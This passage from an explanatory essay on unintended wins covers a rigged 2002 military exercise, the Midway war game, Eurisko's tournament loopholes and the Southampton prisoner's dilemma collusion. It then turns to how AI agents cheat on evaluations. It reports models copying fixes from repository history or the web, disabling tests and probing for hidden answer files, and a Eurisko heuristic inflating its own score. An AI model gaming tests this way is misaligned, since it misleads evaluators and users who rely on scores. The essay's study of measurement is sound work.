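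Kernan's defense holds for some of what the command wanted to learn. He admitted that control had forced Blue into a risky raid on weapons of mass destruction before Blue had prepared as its commander would have liked. But he said "it wasn't so much whether or not he was going to win or lose". The organizers wanted to know whether Blue's staff could take in new intelligence, make a decision and get orders out quickly. A staged target is adequate for testing that, so Van Riper goes too far when he writes that it is difficult to see how any scripted event could be used to assess the concepts.

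Some of the evidence did not depend on what Red did. One of the four main concepts was a standing headquarters, a permanent team of about 55 specialists who could join any commander in a crisis. When Bell's corps had to take over Blue at short notice, the team helped it do in days what had taken weeks or months before, according to Kernan. A new communications system also let Bell plan the landings with more than 400 people while he flew across the country. Bell said that everyone had learned a great deal from the loss of his fleet, and Cash reported that he would "never, ever fight the same way".

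The command's central hypothesis, however, was about fighting an enemy. Myers's *Setting the Mark* (2002), a Joint Force Quarterly article by an analyst at the command, states the hypothesis that if a better headquarters uses operational net assessment and effects-based operations, the force of 2007 will be able to conduct rapid decisive operations against "a determined 2007 enemy". Effects-based operations, another of the four main concepts, meant choosing military, diplomatic and economic actions for their effect on an enemy's will and options. From 29 July, Blue was no longer fighting an enemy who could choose how to respond, so its later success could not confirm the hypothesis.

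Even the scripted victory did not fit the hypothesis very well. Van Riper calculated that Blue had needed 23 days after its first deterrent forces arrived to bring in enough troops and begin its offensive. At the end, Red still held its southern mainland. The exercise also had unintended failures. Control's staff told him afterwards that Blue had carried out many information operations, such as broadcasts meant to influence Red, but for some reason the material had never reached Red's players.

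### The claims of validation

Captain John Carman, the command's spokesman, announced that Millennium Challenge had validated all the major concepts. Kernan counted 11 of them. Signal, the magazine of the defense association AFCEA, reported that the experiment had "tested and validated" new concepts. When Van Riper's complaints became public, General Pace replied, "I actually believe that it was not rigged" (Taipei Times, 2002).

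A retired colonel who supported the concepts also objected to Carman's claim. In a remark to the Army Times, repeated in Fred Kaplan's 2003 article for Slate, he objected to any suggestion that the exercise had proved the concepts and that the military should now buy them.

The command itself soon claimed less. *Did MC 02 validate anything, or was Van Riper right?*, a post from the blog that collected the command's side of the story, reviews the findings the command published on 30 October 2002. The command listed the standing headquarters under "invest now", along with the joint interagency coordination group, which was meant to bring civilian agencies into military planning. It listed effects-based operations and operational net assessment under "needs refinement". The post concludes that Carman was wrong about half of the main concepts by the command's own account. Myers was also more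 careful than Carman, writing that the joint force could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the desired scale, though he expected that it could within the decade.

Sorting the concepts was an improvement, but a recommendation to invest still needed a fair test. The blog's author could find no detailed account of how anyone had tested the interagency group, and accepted it mainly because it sounded sensible. Van Riper's report adds to the doubt. On the first two days he wanted to confuse Blue about whether his general was acting for Red's government, just the sort of problem diplomats and intelligence agencies would have to work out. Control held him back because Blue's interagency staff had real jobs to do and could not cope with it. The shortage of staff was understandable, but it meant the concept was tested on an easier problem than Red was ready to set.

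Other claims relied on the staged events more directly. At a review on 1 August, Bell cited a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign that operational net assessment worked. According to Van Riper, the intelligence for the raid came from a special operations cell inside control, and people later worked backward to connect it to the assessment's database. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who commanded Blue's air forces, praised stealth aircraft for managing to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defenses. Blue may have earned part of this success, since control's message on the afternoon of 29 July listed some missile systems as already destroyed. But using the success as evidence for stealth aircraft would require separating those systems from the ones that control exposed or switched off.

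The strongest evidence against Carman's statement comes from the command's own 752-page final report. In a passage that Zenko quotes, the command wrote that it had eventually constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted". The scripting "ensured a blue team operational victory" and created the conditions for the next phase, the transition out of combat. Van Riper had written much the same in a leaked e-mail in August 2002, calling the event "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue 'win'". The report's opening pages describe Millennium Challenge as the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of its concepts so far. That may well be true of its size and its use of real headquarters, but those pages do not mention that the organizers had decided who would win.

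Few people outside the military could have read the later passage at the time. In 2002 officials promised a report to Congress by the fall, according to DVIDS, but Jones dates the final report's public release to 2012. A former member of the command's staff, commenting on the Fabius Maximus post, complained that the command had marked its findings for official use only and so could not answer its critics properly. For about a decade, the public could read the claim of validation and the denial of rigging, but not the admission that control had scripted Blue's victory. Jones reports that after the exercise, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked Kernan what the command had learned that it "ought to apply to Iraq".

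### The dispute over Unified Vision 2001

Much the same had happened the year before in Unified Vision, when control credited Blue with destroying missiles it had never located. That experiment, held in May 2001 with Central Command and Special Operations Command, simulated a major regional threat from the Middle East. *Pre-9-11 Exercise Forecasted First War of 21st Century* (Garamone, 2002) quotes one of the organizers, Dave Ozolek, as saying that "Nostradamus couldn't have nailed the first battle of the next war any closer".

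Correctly forecasting where a war will happen does not show that a way of fighting it works. The former staff member who commented on the Fabius Maximus blog also recalled that the command's literature on Unified Vision had attributed supportive remarks to Van Riper that he did not make. The commenter thought this fully justified Van Riper's e-mail the following year distancing himself from the command's conclusions. This is one person's recollection, but the commenter had worked on the command's side and also thought the press had treated the command unfairly.

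The command then built on Unified Vision. Myers writes that its findings, together with a series of smaller experiments, produced a "mature concept" ready for rigorous analysis in Millennium Challenge. Cash said that the two participating commands had taken some of Unified Vision's lessons straight into the war in Afghanistan. Some of those lessons may have been sound. But if a favorable ruling by control helps a concept pass one experiment, people begin the next with more confidence in the concept than the evidence supports. Van Riper told the Army Times that his main worry was that future forces would use ideas that had "never been properly grounded in any sort of an experiment".

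OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail* reports that years later he was still asking the command to explain publicly how Millennium Challenge had influenced the Defense Department's view of effects-based operations. Refloating the ships let thousands of people continue training, and even the scripted landings gave Blue's staff real planning work, but neither decision required the command to treat Blue's eventual victory as evidence for its concepts. The command could have reset the exercise, scripted the rest, and reported from the start that, as of 29 July, the experiment no longer tested Blue against a thinking enemy.

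## Earlier cases: the Midway war game and the Eurisko program

In the Midway war game, sixty years before the controllers of Millennium Challenge refloated Blue's fleet, a Japanese admiral reportedly refloated two aircraft carriers. There is little evidence for the story, which is usually told as a simple tale of arrogance, and part of what he did is easier to defend than that version suggests.

### The war game before Midway

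From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto gathered the commanders who would soon attack Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, for a tabletop rehearsal aboard the battleship *Yamato*. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, ran the game and served as chief umpire. The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by curator Rob Doane, describes how the player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway's airfield against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the number to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* stayed sunk but returned in a later game covering the next planned operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships.

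All of this comes from Mitsuo Fuchida, who had led the air attack on Pearl Harbor and attended the game as commander of *Akagi*'s air group. In a 1951 book with Masatake Okumiya, he wrote that every operation in the games went through "without the slightest difficulty", largely because Ugaki kept setting aside the umpires' rulings. If anybody kept records of the game, they did not survive the war.

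Historians have found errors in other parts of Fuchida's account. He claimed that Japan's aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. His book criticized Japan's wartime leaders, so a high-handed chief of staff suited its argument. The dice story may still be true, but nobody can check it. In *Shattered Sword*, a history of the battle, Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully are just as scathing about the game, calling it "four days of scripted silliness".

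Doane argues that even if Fuchida's story is accurate, reducing the hits was reasonable. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway found the carriers, dropped dozens of bombs and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers of the time could not hit a ship maneuvering at speed. By that standard, even three hits was generous to the Americans. But the B-17s failed a month after the game, so Ugaki could not have used this evidence. According to Doane, he doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. Ugaki seems to have reached a sensible number partly for a bad reason, since he was wrong about American aggression. The bombers came almost exactly as they had in the game.

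In the battle itself, dive bombers from American carriers hit *Soryu* three times, *Akagi* twice and *Kaga* four times, according to the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey. The total of nine matches the umpire's dice, but the aircraft and method of attack were different from those in the war game, and luck helped the dive bombers. *The Victory—Barely* (Cox, 2017), a history by the director of the US Navy's history office, calls the nearly simultaneous arrival of three squadrons "a total fluke" after a series of failed attacks. The battle therefore does not prove that the dice were right.

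Some popular versions of the story leave out the type of aircraft. In one from the Navy League, the officer playing the Americans did "exactly what Nimitz did", and the umpire ruled it "impossible". Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander, had carriers waiting northeast of Midway, but in Fuchida's story the bombers flew from the island.

Ugaki neglected to ask whether Japan would still have enough strength to win if the Americans hit first, by whatever means. That question did not depend on bombing accuracy. He could have kept his count of three hits and also played the battle on with both carriers gone. The UK Ministry of Defence's warning about nudging results toward the average applies here. Unlike Millennium Challenge, the game had no live troops on a schedule, so another run would have taken little more than the officers' time.

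The return of *Kaga* is harder to justify than the reduced hits, because the later operation was supposed to follow Midway and a carrier lost there would not have been available. Planners can usefully study the later operation with a full fleet, but their conclusions hold only if the fleet loses no ships at Midway.

### Eurisko's winning fleet

In 1981 the publisher of Traveller, a science-fiction game, held tournaments in which players designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits and fought each other. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, won one of them over the July 4 weekend in San Mateo, California, with a fleet that his program Eurisko had helped design. According to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), Lenat had never played the game before, and the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. The ranking claim is slightly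 too strong, because Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) lists two other national tournaments that year, with different winners and no play-off. *Note to Self* suggests that Lenat would have beaten both winners, since they had conventional fleets.

Lenat's *EURISKO*, a journal paper from 1983, explains how the program worked. Lenat gave the program 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko altered the fleet, threw out illegal designs and simulated a battle between two versions. It compared the winner with the loser and wrote general design rules that would have favored the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles and used the rules that fit them to guide its next changes. According to Johnson, Eurisko ran about 10,000 simulated battles before the tournament.

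The game's designers had also used a computer. Their linear programming model, a standard way of finding the best mix of things under fixed limits, had convinced them that about 20 giant ships was the best fleet. Most entrants brought something similar. Eurisko ended up with 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small missile weapons. Lenat gives the numbers for a typical tournament battle:

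| Exchanges of fire completed | Eurisko's ships | Opponent's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

In the first exchange, Eurisko lost three times as many ships as its opponent, but these were only 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 25% of its own. The opponent's firepower therefore shrank faster, and its position got worse with every exchange.

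Other features exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The most notorious feature was a tiny, agile ship that hardly any enemy could hit. Eurisko discovered it by accident when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated battle and the other side kept missing it. The rules also let damaged ships withdraw and repair themselves, so a losing fleet could leave the tiny ship in front, repair everything else behind it and start the battle again as often as necessary. In the final, Lenat's opponent also had heavily armored ships but no way to counter this tactic. After Lenat explained it, the opponent surrendered without fighting.

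The mass of armored ships was a good solution to the tournament's design problem, and the runner-up had arrived at a similar fleet. The repair trick is more doubtful. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, Pete considers the main fleet fair but the trick "way over the line". He thinks the referee should have disallowed it and made the two finalists fight. Like the naval officer's rescoring of Millennium Challenge, this would have removed one suspect advantage and kept the rest of the result. The earlier rounds would have stood because Lenat did not use his specialty ships until the final.

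Another player in the discussion would have disqualified the whole fleet because it needed disposable fuel tanks to reach the battle. Someone replied by quoting the tournament rules, which required a fleet to be able to reach the battle but not to leave it. They added that organizers who want realism should write it into the rules beforehand, and that the game was already unrealistic because it allowed unlimited free missiles.

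Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries "unrealistic loopholes" and doubted that they had much use in real naval design, but his goal was to win the tournament. His victory is therefore good evidence of skill at designing fleets for the tournament's rules, though it is almost no evidence of how to build a navy.

Lenat took a very different view when a loophole appeared in his own scoring. Eurisko gave each of its heuristics, or rules of thumb, a score for its worth. One new heuristic quickly reached 999, nearly the maximum, and Lenat could not see what was good about it. He found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, including any safeguard he might add, so he moved a small part of the code out of their reach. He was right to treat this as a fault, because the score was meant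 to identify useful heuristics and this one did no useful work.

### The second win and the request to stay away

The tournament's directors were "chagrined" by the result, Lenat wrote, and changed the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless.

*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of the changes, shows that the directors had reasons besides Lenat's victory. Some games had gone on for 550 rounds without a result. Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, and certain ships were statistically impossible to hit. These faults would have spoiled the tournament whoever won it. Housman proposed limited ammunition, a time limit for each turn, a dice roll that would always hit a fighter, and an end to repairs. He had already tried the changes in consolation matches.

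Lenat and Eurisko won again anyway, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armor. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but Lenat reports that most of Eurisko's general rules still worked. The most important was to choose a value close to, but not at, the extreme in almost every design decision. This rule had produced a fleet of 96 ships in 1981, when the limit was 100, and in 1982 it produced a ship with practically no defense. Ships of this kind made the last opponent resign before firing a shot.

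The second win is good evidence that Lenat and his program were skilled at finding ways to win, because they found another after the directors had closed off the most notorious one. Some AI agents have done the same after evaluators fixed a test. The second win also makes it less likely that the 1981 victory depended entirely on the repair trick.

How quickly they adapted is less certain. Lenat told Johnson that the directors announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and that in the first year a week would not have been long enough to design a winning fleet. But the copy of Housman's draft in Stanford's computer archive is dated 4 February 1982 and is in a directory with Lenat's initials. One of the commenters on the draft had discussed the changes with Housman. The final rules may have differed from the draft, but Lenat probably knew months ahead that the rules might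 remove repairs and limit the supply of missiles.

Nobody seems to have published the 1982 fleet, either. Hobby Pages describes an unsuccessful search for it. Pete suspects that the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the others down, which would have been a new loophole, but he admits this is speculation.

It is also unclear how much of the ability belonged to the program. Lenat's own impression was that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. He let the program run overnight and reviewed its results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs, while he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time, and "neither party could have won alone". A run without his morning selection would have been a much better test of the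 program.

Outsiders could not run that test for decades. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame writes that Lenat kept the code to himself at the time and later said he had no copy. White_Flame began looking for the code in November 2023 and found it in public archives. A version that runs is now in seveno4's online code repository, *EURISKO*. It is unclear whether the Traveller part survives.

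When Lenat wrote his 1983 paper, he was looking forward to that year's tournament, which would also ban the disposable fuel tanks. He did not enter. He told Johnson that the organizers had asked him to stay away and had said they would end the tournaments if he won again. Asking him to stay away went further than forbidding a move, because it removed the competitor best at finding new ones. The choice was understandable for a hobby, since few people want to spend weeks on a fleet and surrender it within minutes. But later winners had not faced the designer who had won under two sets of rules.

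### The prisoner's dilemma competition of 2004

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual scoring, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and remember earlier moves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of this version, and the strategy tit-for-tat won them by cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's last move.

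For the 20th anniversary, a new competition drew 223 programs, and each played all the others. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, a news report, says that teams could submit several programs and that 60 came from the University of Southampton. These began each match with a set series of five to ten moves so that they could recognize one another. When two of them met, one then defected for the rest of the match while the other cooperated and took the losses. The Southampton programs defected against everybody else. The rules banned outside communication, and the competition sometimes garbled moves, so the team used coding theory to make the signals reliable (University of Southampton, 2004). Its programs took the top three places.

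A rough calculation shows how much the partners helped. Suppose that one Southampton program was the chosen winner and the other 59 sacrificed themselves, and ignore the opening moves and the noise. The winner gets 5 points a round from 59 of its 222 opponents, which contributes 5 × 59/222 ≈ 1.33 to its average. A tit-for-tat player gets about 1 point a round from each of the 60 Southampton programs and at most 3 from the other 162 opponents, for an average of no more than

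(60 × 1 + 162 × 3) / 222 ≈ 2.46

The chosen winner can beat this by averaging just over 1.5 points against the 163 outsiders, about half of what each player gets when both cooperate. Most of its advantage comes from its partners, who raise its score and lower everyone else's.

Agoraphilia's *Rumors of Tit-for-Tat's Death Greatly Exaggerated* (2004) rejected the idea that a better strategy had displaced tit-for-tat. In a comment on Bertram's *Iterated PD* (2004), the economist John Quiggin objected that whether the team had "won" depended on the measure. The scoring supports him, because the team did well only if one counts just its best programs. A Southampton pair earned 5 points a round between them, while two ordinary cooperators earned 6, and the programs that sacrificed themselves must have scored terribly.

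If the competition was meant to find the best strategy for someone playing among strangers, the win was an artifact of letting one team supply more than a quarter of the players. But it was a real finding about collusion, because it showed that programs could collude using only their moves in the game. The team broke no rule on the number of entries, and its university openly described the solution as one that let programs "collude". Rogers, Dash and colleagues later published the method as research on coordination in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007).

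Recognition can also arise without a team planning it. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, studied 164 strategies in simulated populations where successful strategies spread, and saw strategies emerge that could recognize their own kind. The sacrifice is less likely to arise this way, because a program that gives away its points would leave few copies. It makes sense when one owner controls many programs and cares only about the best result. That could also happen outside a competition, for example if one bidder ran several accounts in an auction.

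Organizers can try to prevent this by limiting each team to one entry. But teams could still agree in advance to help each other under separate names, and no general procedure can detect every group that disguises its signals.

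## The case for not counting an unintended win

An organizer can refuse to count an unintended win without thinking that the winner did anything wrong. The argument is that people treat a score as evidence of the target ability, and a win by other means does not show that ability. Counting it misleads anyone who relies on the score and makes systems that kept to the task look worse. On this view, the organizer should score the win as a failure or remove it. Kernan reasoned in much this way when he blamed the loss of Blue's fleet on where the simulation had put the ships. CAISI made the argument most fully in a series of articles on AI agents from late 2025.

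### CAISI's definition of cheating

Hamin and Edelman write in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built the task, and its solution "subverts the validity of the measurement". This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, so a model can cheat without breaking any written rule.

CAISI doesn't consider what the model understood because its concern is whether a result will generalize beyond the test. This also lets evaluators correct a score without first settling what the model understood, which they often couldn't do. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described those attempts as wrong less than half the time, and some may really have misunderstood the rules.

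Evaluators who are more interested in disposition use other definitions. AISI counts any action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not it works. *OWE-Bench* counts an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, but includes attempts that the agent later reversed. These definitions can produce much higher rates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's cybersecurity tests. That figure covers attempts, most of which may have gained the model nothing, and only shortcuts that led to a pass can inflate a score.

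CAISI divides cheating into two types. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scorer without doing the task.

### Rates in coding and cybersecurity tests

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI searched the records of evaluations it had already run. Three AI models reviewed each record, given a list of known shortcuts for the benchmark, examples of what to flag and what to ignore, the intended solution and the original score. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case of successful cheating.

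The searches covered SWE-bench Verified, an internal version of CVE-Bench, and Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Benchmark | Shortcut | Models that passed with it | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (three times), o3 (once) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code | o3 (twice) | 0.1% |
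| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code only for the tests | o4-mini (five times) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Crashing the server without using the specified vulnerability | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o | 4.8% |

These rates are low, but Hamin and Edelman call them lower bounds because the reviewers may have missed some cases. They are also averages across models, which can hide large differences. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini attempted 498 tasks and passed about 1% of them by disabling checks or catering to the tests, while none of the other four models passed any that way.

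The higher rate on CVE-Bench came largely from a few tasks with loopholes that several models found. The benchmark's developers, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, report the same problem in *CVE-Bench v2.0*. An agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model, kept passing a complicated task in which it was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The agent was contacting the server itself. In nine other tasks, the developers replaced a loose check with a stricter one, and agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

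### Agents that found the answers

Two of the cases that CAISI cites from other evaluators involve agents looking up answers. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified found that the stored history of its software projects still contained later changes, including the fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites the original report, a GitHub issue titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation".

The benchmark's maintainers publish the records of submitted runs, so outsiders could check how much the leak had affected the leaderboard. When CAISI checked its own records, it found that Opus 4 had viewed some later changes but never the official fix for the bug it was working on. The maintainers have since removed the later history.

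The leak mattered much more for IQuest-Coder-V1, an open-source coding model whose developer had reported a score of 81.4%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the history. The developer reran the test without the leak and published a corrected score of 76.2%, according to AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

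Removing the history doesn't help much if the agent can go online. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes an agent that, once the local copy was clean, searched GitHub for the project and its fix. In Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8, Jain reports that the model found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the stored history in 9%.

The other case comes from the evaluation company Scale AI. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents made by Perplexity. Blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, reduced performance by about 15%, but only on questions for which an agent had found a copy of the benchmark with the answers. These made up about 3% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For the agent Sonar Pro, there were 84 such questions. If the drop was 15 percentage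 points, Sonar Pro lost about 13 correct answers, or half a point on the whole test. CAISI's summary, that blocking Hugging Face reduced models' performance by about 15%, makes the effect sound much bigger than it was.

Half a point can still matter when the leading models have similar scores, and Hugging Face was not the only source of leaks. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam also fell when Han and colleagues limited searches to pages older than the benchmark. But newer pages can contain legitimate information as well as leaked answers, so cheating did not account for all of that drop.

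The study's method is more useful than its headline number. Agents did better on questions with leaked answers, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore had the agents answer the same questions again with the site blocked, which showed that the leak had helped.

A later paper, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), distinguishes three degrees of leakage. An agent may find only a link that names the benchmark, or context that narrows the search, or the answer itself. Only finding the answer makes the agent's own reasoning completely unnecessary.

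### Linking a shortcut to a score

The 2026 audits found much higher rates than CAISI had, at least on some benchmarks. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%) relied on a shortcut. Usually the agent had found the paper a problem was based on and copied its solution. Five of the groups of runs they audited had no passing runs that relied on a shortcut. Some other groups contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

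Shao and colleagues counted a run only when they had evidence that the test made a shortcut available, the agent used it, and the scorer gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden file and then ignores it has still earned its pass. But one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission, and that pass is worthless even though the agent exploited nothing.

A pass can be legitimate even when the model was trying to cheat. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests without fixing the bug. When the model had not seen the official fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches were that fix. If a bug is small, repairing it may be the shortest way to pass the tests. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), agents told to find shortcuts passed 4,848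 times, and an AI judge considered a quarter of those passes legitimate.

The reverse mistake is also easy to make, because a shortcut can look like good work. In one test that Shao and colleagues describe, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the order, although it had learned nothing about causes from the data. The submitted code contained nothing improper, and an evaluator could spot the problem only by knowing how the test produced its data.

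So an evaluator needs to show that the shortcut produced the pass, not just that a shortcut existed. Wang and colleagues built a tool that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. In the *Scalable* study, 22% of 1,860 tasks had a shortcut that agents could find when told to look. Both findings are good reasons to repair the benchmarks, but neither shows how much of any published score came from cheating. Rajan found that 134 systems passed exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, but most of the gap arose because the exploitable tasks were ones that could be passed at all.

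An agent can also get the right result by the wrong method. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes reached the correct end state but broke the required procedure. These are failures if the target ability includes following the procedure, as it would for an agent that handles payments, but successes if only the end state matters.

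### Honest passes can mislead too

Even with the shortcuts removed, a score may not support the claim people want to make. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed patches from five AI models alongside the original human fixes. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Many patches that passed the tests were not good enough for the maintainers to accept, so a score can overstate how useful an agent's work is even when the agent doesn't cheat.

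Tests can also fail correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least 59.4% of which had tests that rejected correct solutions. On SWE-bench Pro, 75 of 731 tasks had tests so narrow that they accepted little besides the official fix, according to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a summary of a paper by Zheng and colleagues. An evaluator who removes undeserved passes but leaves undeserved failures makes the scores stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

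### Unequal gains from the same loophole

A loophole can distort the ranking of models as well as inflate their scores, because some models gain much more from it than others. Vaughan reports that GLM-5.2 scored 78.8% on SWE-bench Pro with the leaks open and 57.3% with them closed, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 50.0% to 49.1%. Closing the leaks therefore removed more than two thirds of GLM-5.2's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GLM-5.2's own developer had acknowledged that the model learned during training to read protected files and probe for hidden tests.

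Rankings can also change. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort ranked 15th under the usual conditions and eighth with the leaks closed, because its score barely changed while others fell. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, went from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 to 3.6 points behind it. Cursor had no commercial reason to publish that result, which makes it more believable.

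We don't know whether Opus 4.6 held back or was worse at finding answers. The difference matters little to a customer choosing a model to fix new bugs, since nobody has published those fixes yet. But a customer who wants a research assistant might be happy with an agent that finds the right paper and copies the solution, as many agents did on Frontier Science. Counting those wins misleads people only if they take the score as evidence that the agent can work out the solution itself.

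Correcting scores afterward also creates a fairness problem, because it depends on detecting the cheating. In a check against human labels, the detector that Shao and colleagues used found 29 of 38 copied solutions. A model that leaves fewer traces would keep more of its undeserved passes than one that cheats openly. Closing the loophole for every model avoids this problem.

### What a failing score implies

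The main objection to scoring an unintended win as a failure is that it treats the system as unable to do the task honestly, and the run doesn't show that. A little algebra shows how much this can matter. Let *P* be the reported pass rate, *r* the share of passes that relied on a shortcut, and *h* the share of those passes that the system would have achieved without it. Its honest score is then

*P*(1 − *r*) + *Prh*

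Counting all the unintended wins as successes assumes that *h* is 1, and scoring them as failures assumes that it is 0. Excluding those tasks from the total gives *P*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *Pr*), which is correct if the system would have done as well on them as it did on the rest.

A rerun of three models with the leaks closed suggests which assumption was closest. The two middle columns are estimates from the published figures.

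| Model and benchmark | Wins counted | Wins scored as failures | Wins removed | Rerun with leaks closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87% | 32% | 71% | 73% |
| IQuest-Coder-V1, SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 61% | 77% | 76% |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Pro | 79% | 58% | 73% | 57% |

The estimates for GLM-5.2 are the least certain. Vaughan counts 103 tasks in which the model read answer files and 49 in which it found answers online, and the calculation assumes that no task is in both groups and that the model passed every one. The reruns are also imperfect, because results vary by chance and blocking the internet can remove legitimate help along with the answers.

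Still, the differences are too large to ignore. Opus 4.8 and IQuest-Coder-V1 could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks they looked up. Scoring those wins as failures would make Opus 4.8's score about 41 points too low, whereas the leaks raised it by 14 points. GLM-5.2 could apparently have solved almost none of its looked-up tasks, so scoring those as failures gives it nearly the right score.

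A defender of giving unintended wins a failing score can reply that a zero means only that the system did not demonstrate the ability. Teachers give zero for a copied exam answer without claiming that the student could never have solved the problem. Zhu and colleagues take this position for CVE-Bench, where a task counts as complete only if the agent "demonstrates the required capability". On this reading, 32% is a minimum for what Opus 4.8 can do. Reporting a minimum is legitimate, but people who see it on a leaderboard will take it as an estimate of the model's ability unless somebody tells them otherwise.

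When shortcuts are rare, whether they count hardly matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes 712 attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An AI judge flagged 24 of the 500 passes as cheating, and scoring them as failures lowered the result from 70.2% to 66.9%. If the judge was right, the score without cheating is somewhere between those two numbers.

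Removing the wins from the total also gives a system an incentive to cheat on tasks it would otherwise fail, because dropping those tasks raises its score. This is why removal inflates GLM-5.2's score by about 16 points. CAISI suggests discarding runs by hand when cheating is rare, but automatically marking them as failures when it is common, so that models can't gain by ignoring the rules. This policy is sensible for a competition, but like Kernan's shortage of transport aircraft, it has no bearing on what the winner could have done.

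An evaluator can occasionally tell from the run itself whether to count a win. Han and colleagues describe an agent that worked out a wrong answer, then found the leaked one and used that instead. An evaluator can fairly mark that attempt as a failure. If the agent's own answer had been right and it had used the leak only to check, the evaluator could fairly have counted it. But when an agent copies a fix straight away, the evaluator has no honest attempt to judge.

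## The case for treating the unintended win as the finding

People who want to keep an unintended win usually have a different kind of test in mind. Most benchmarks compare models at a task, but organizers also run tests to find out how badly things could go against a capable opponent. For these tests, the argument has four steps:

1. The purpose of the test is to show what a capable opponent or system could do.
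2. Such an opponent does not have to follow the designer's plan.
3. A win that surprises the designer therefore reveals something the designer failed to imagine.
4. So an organizer who removes the win removes the most informative result.

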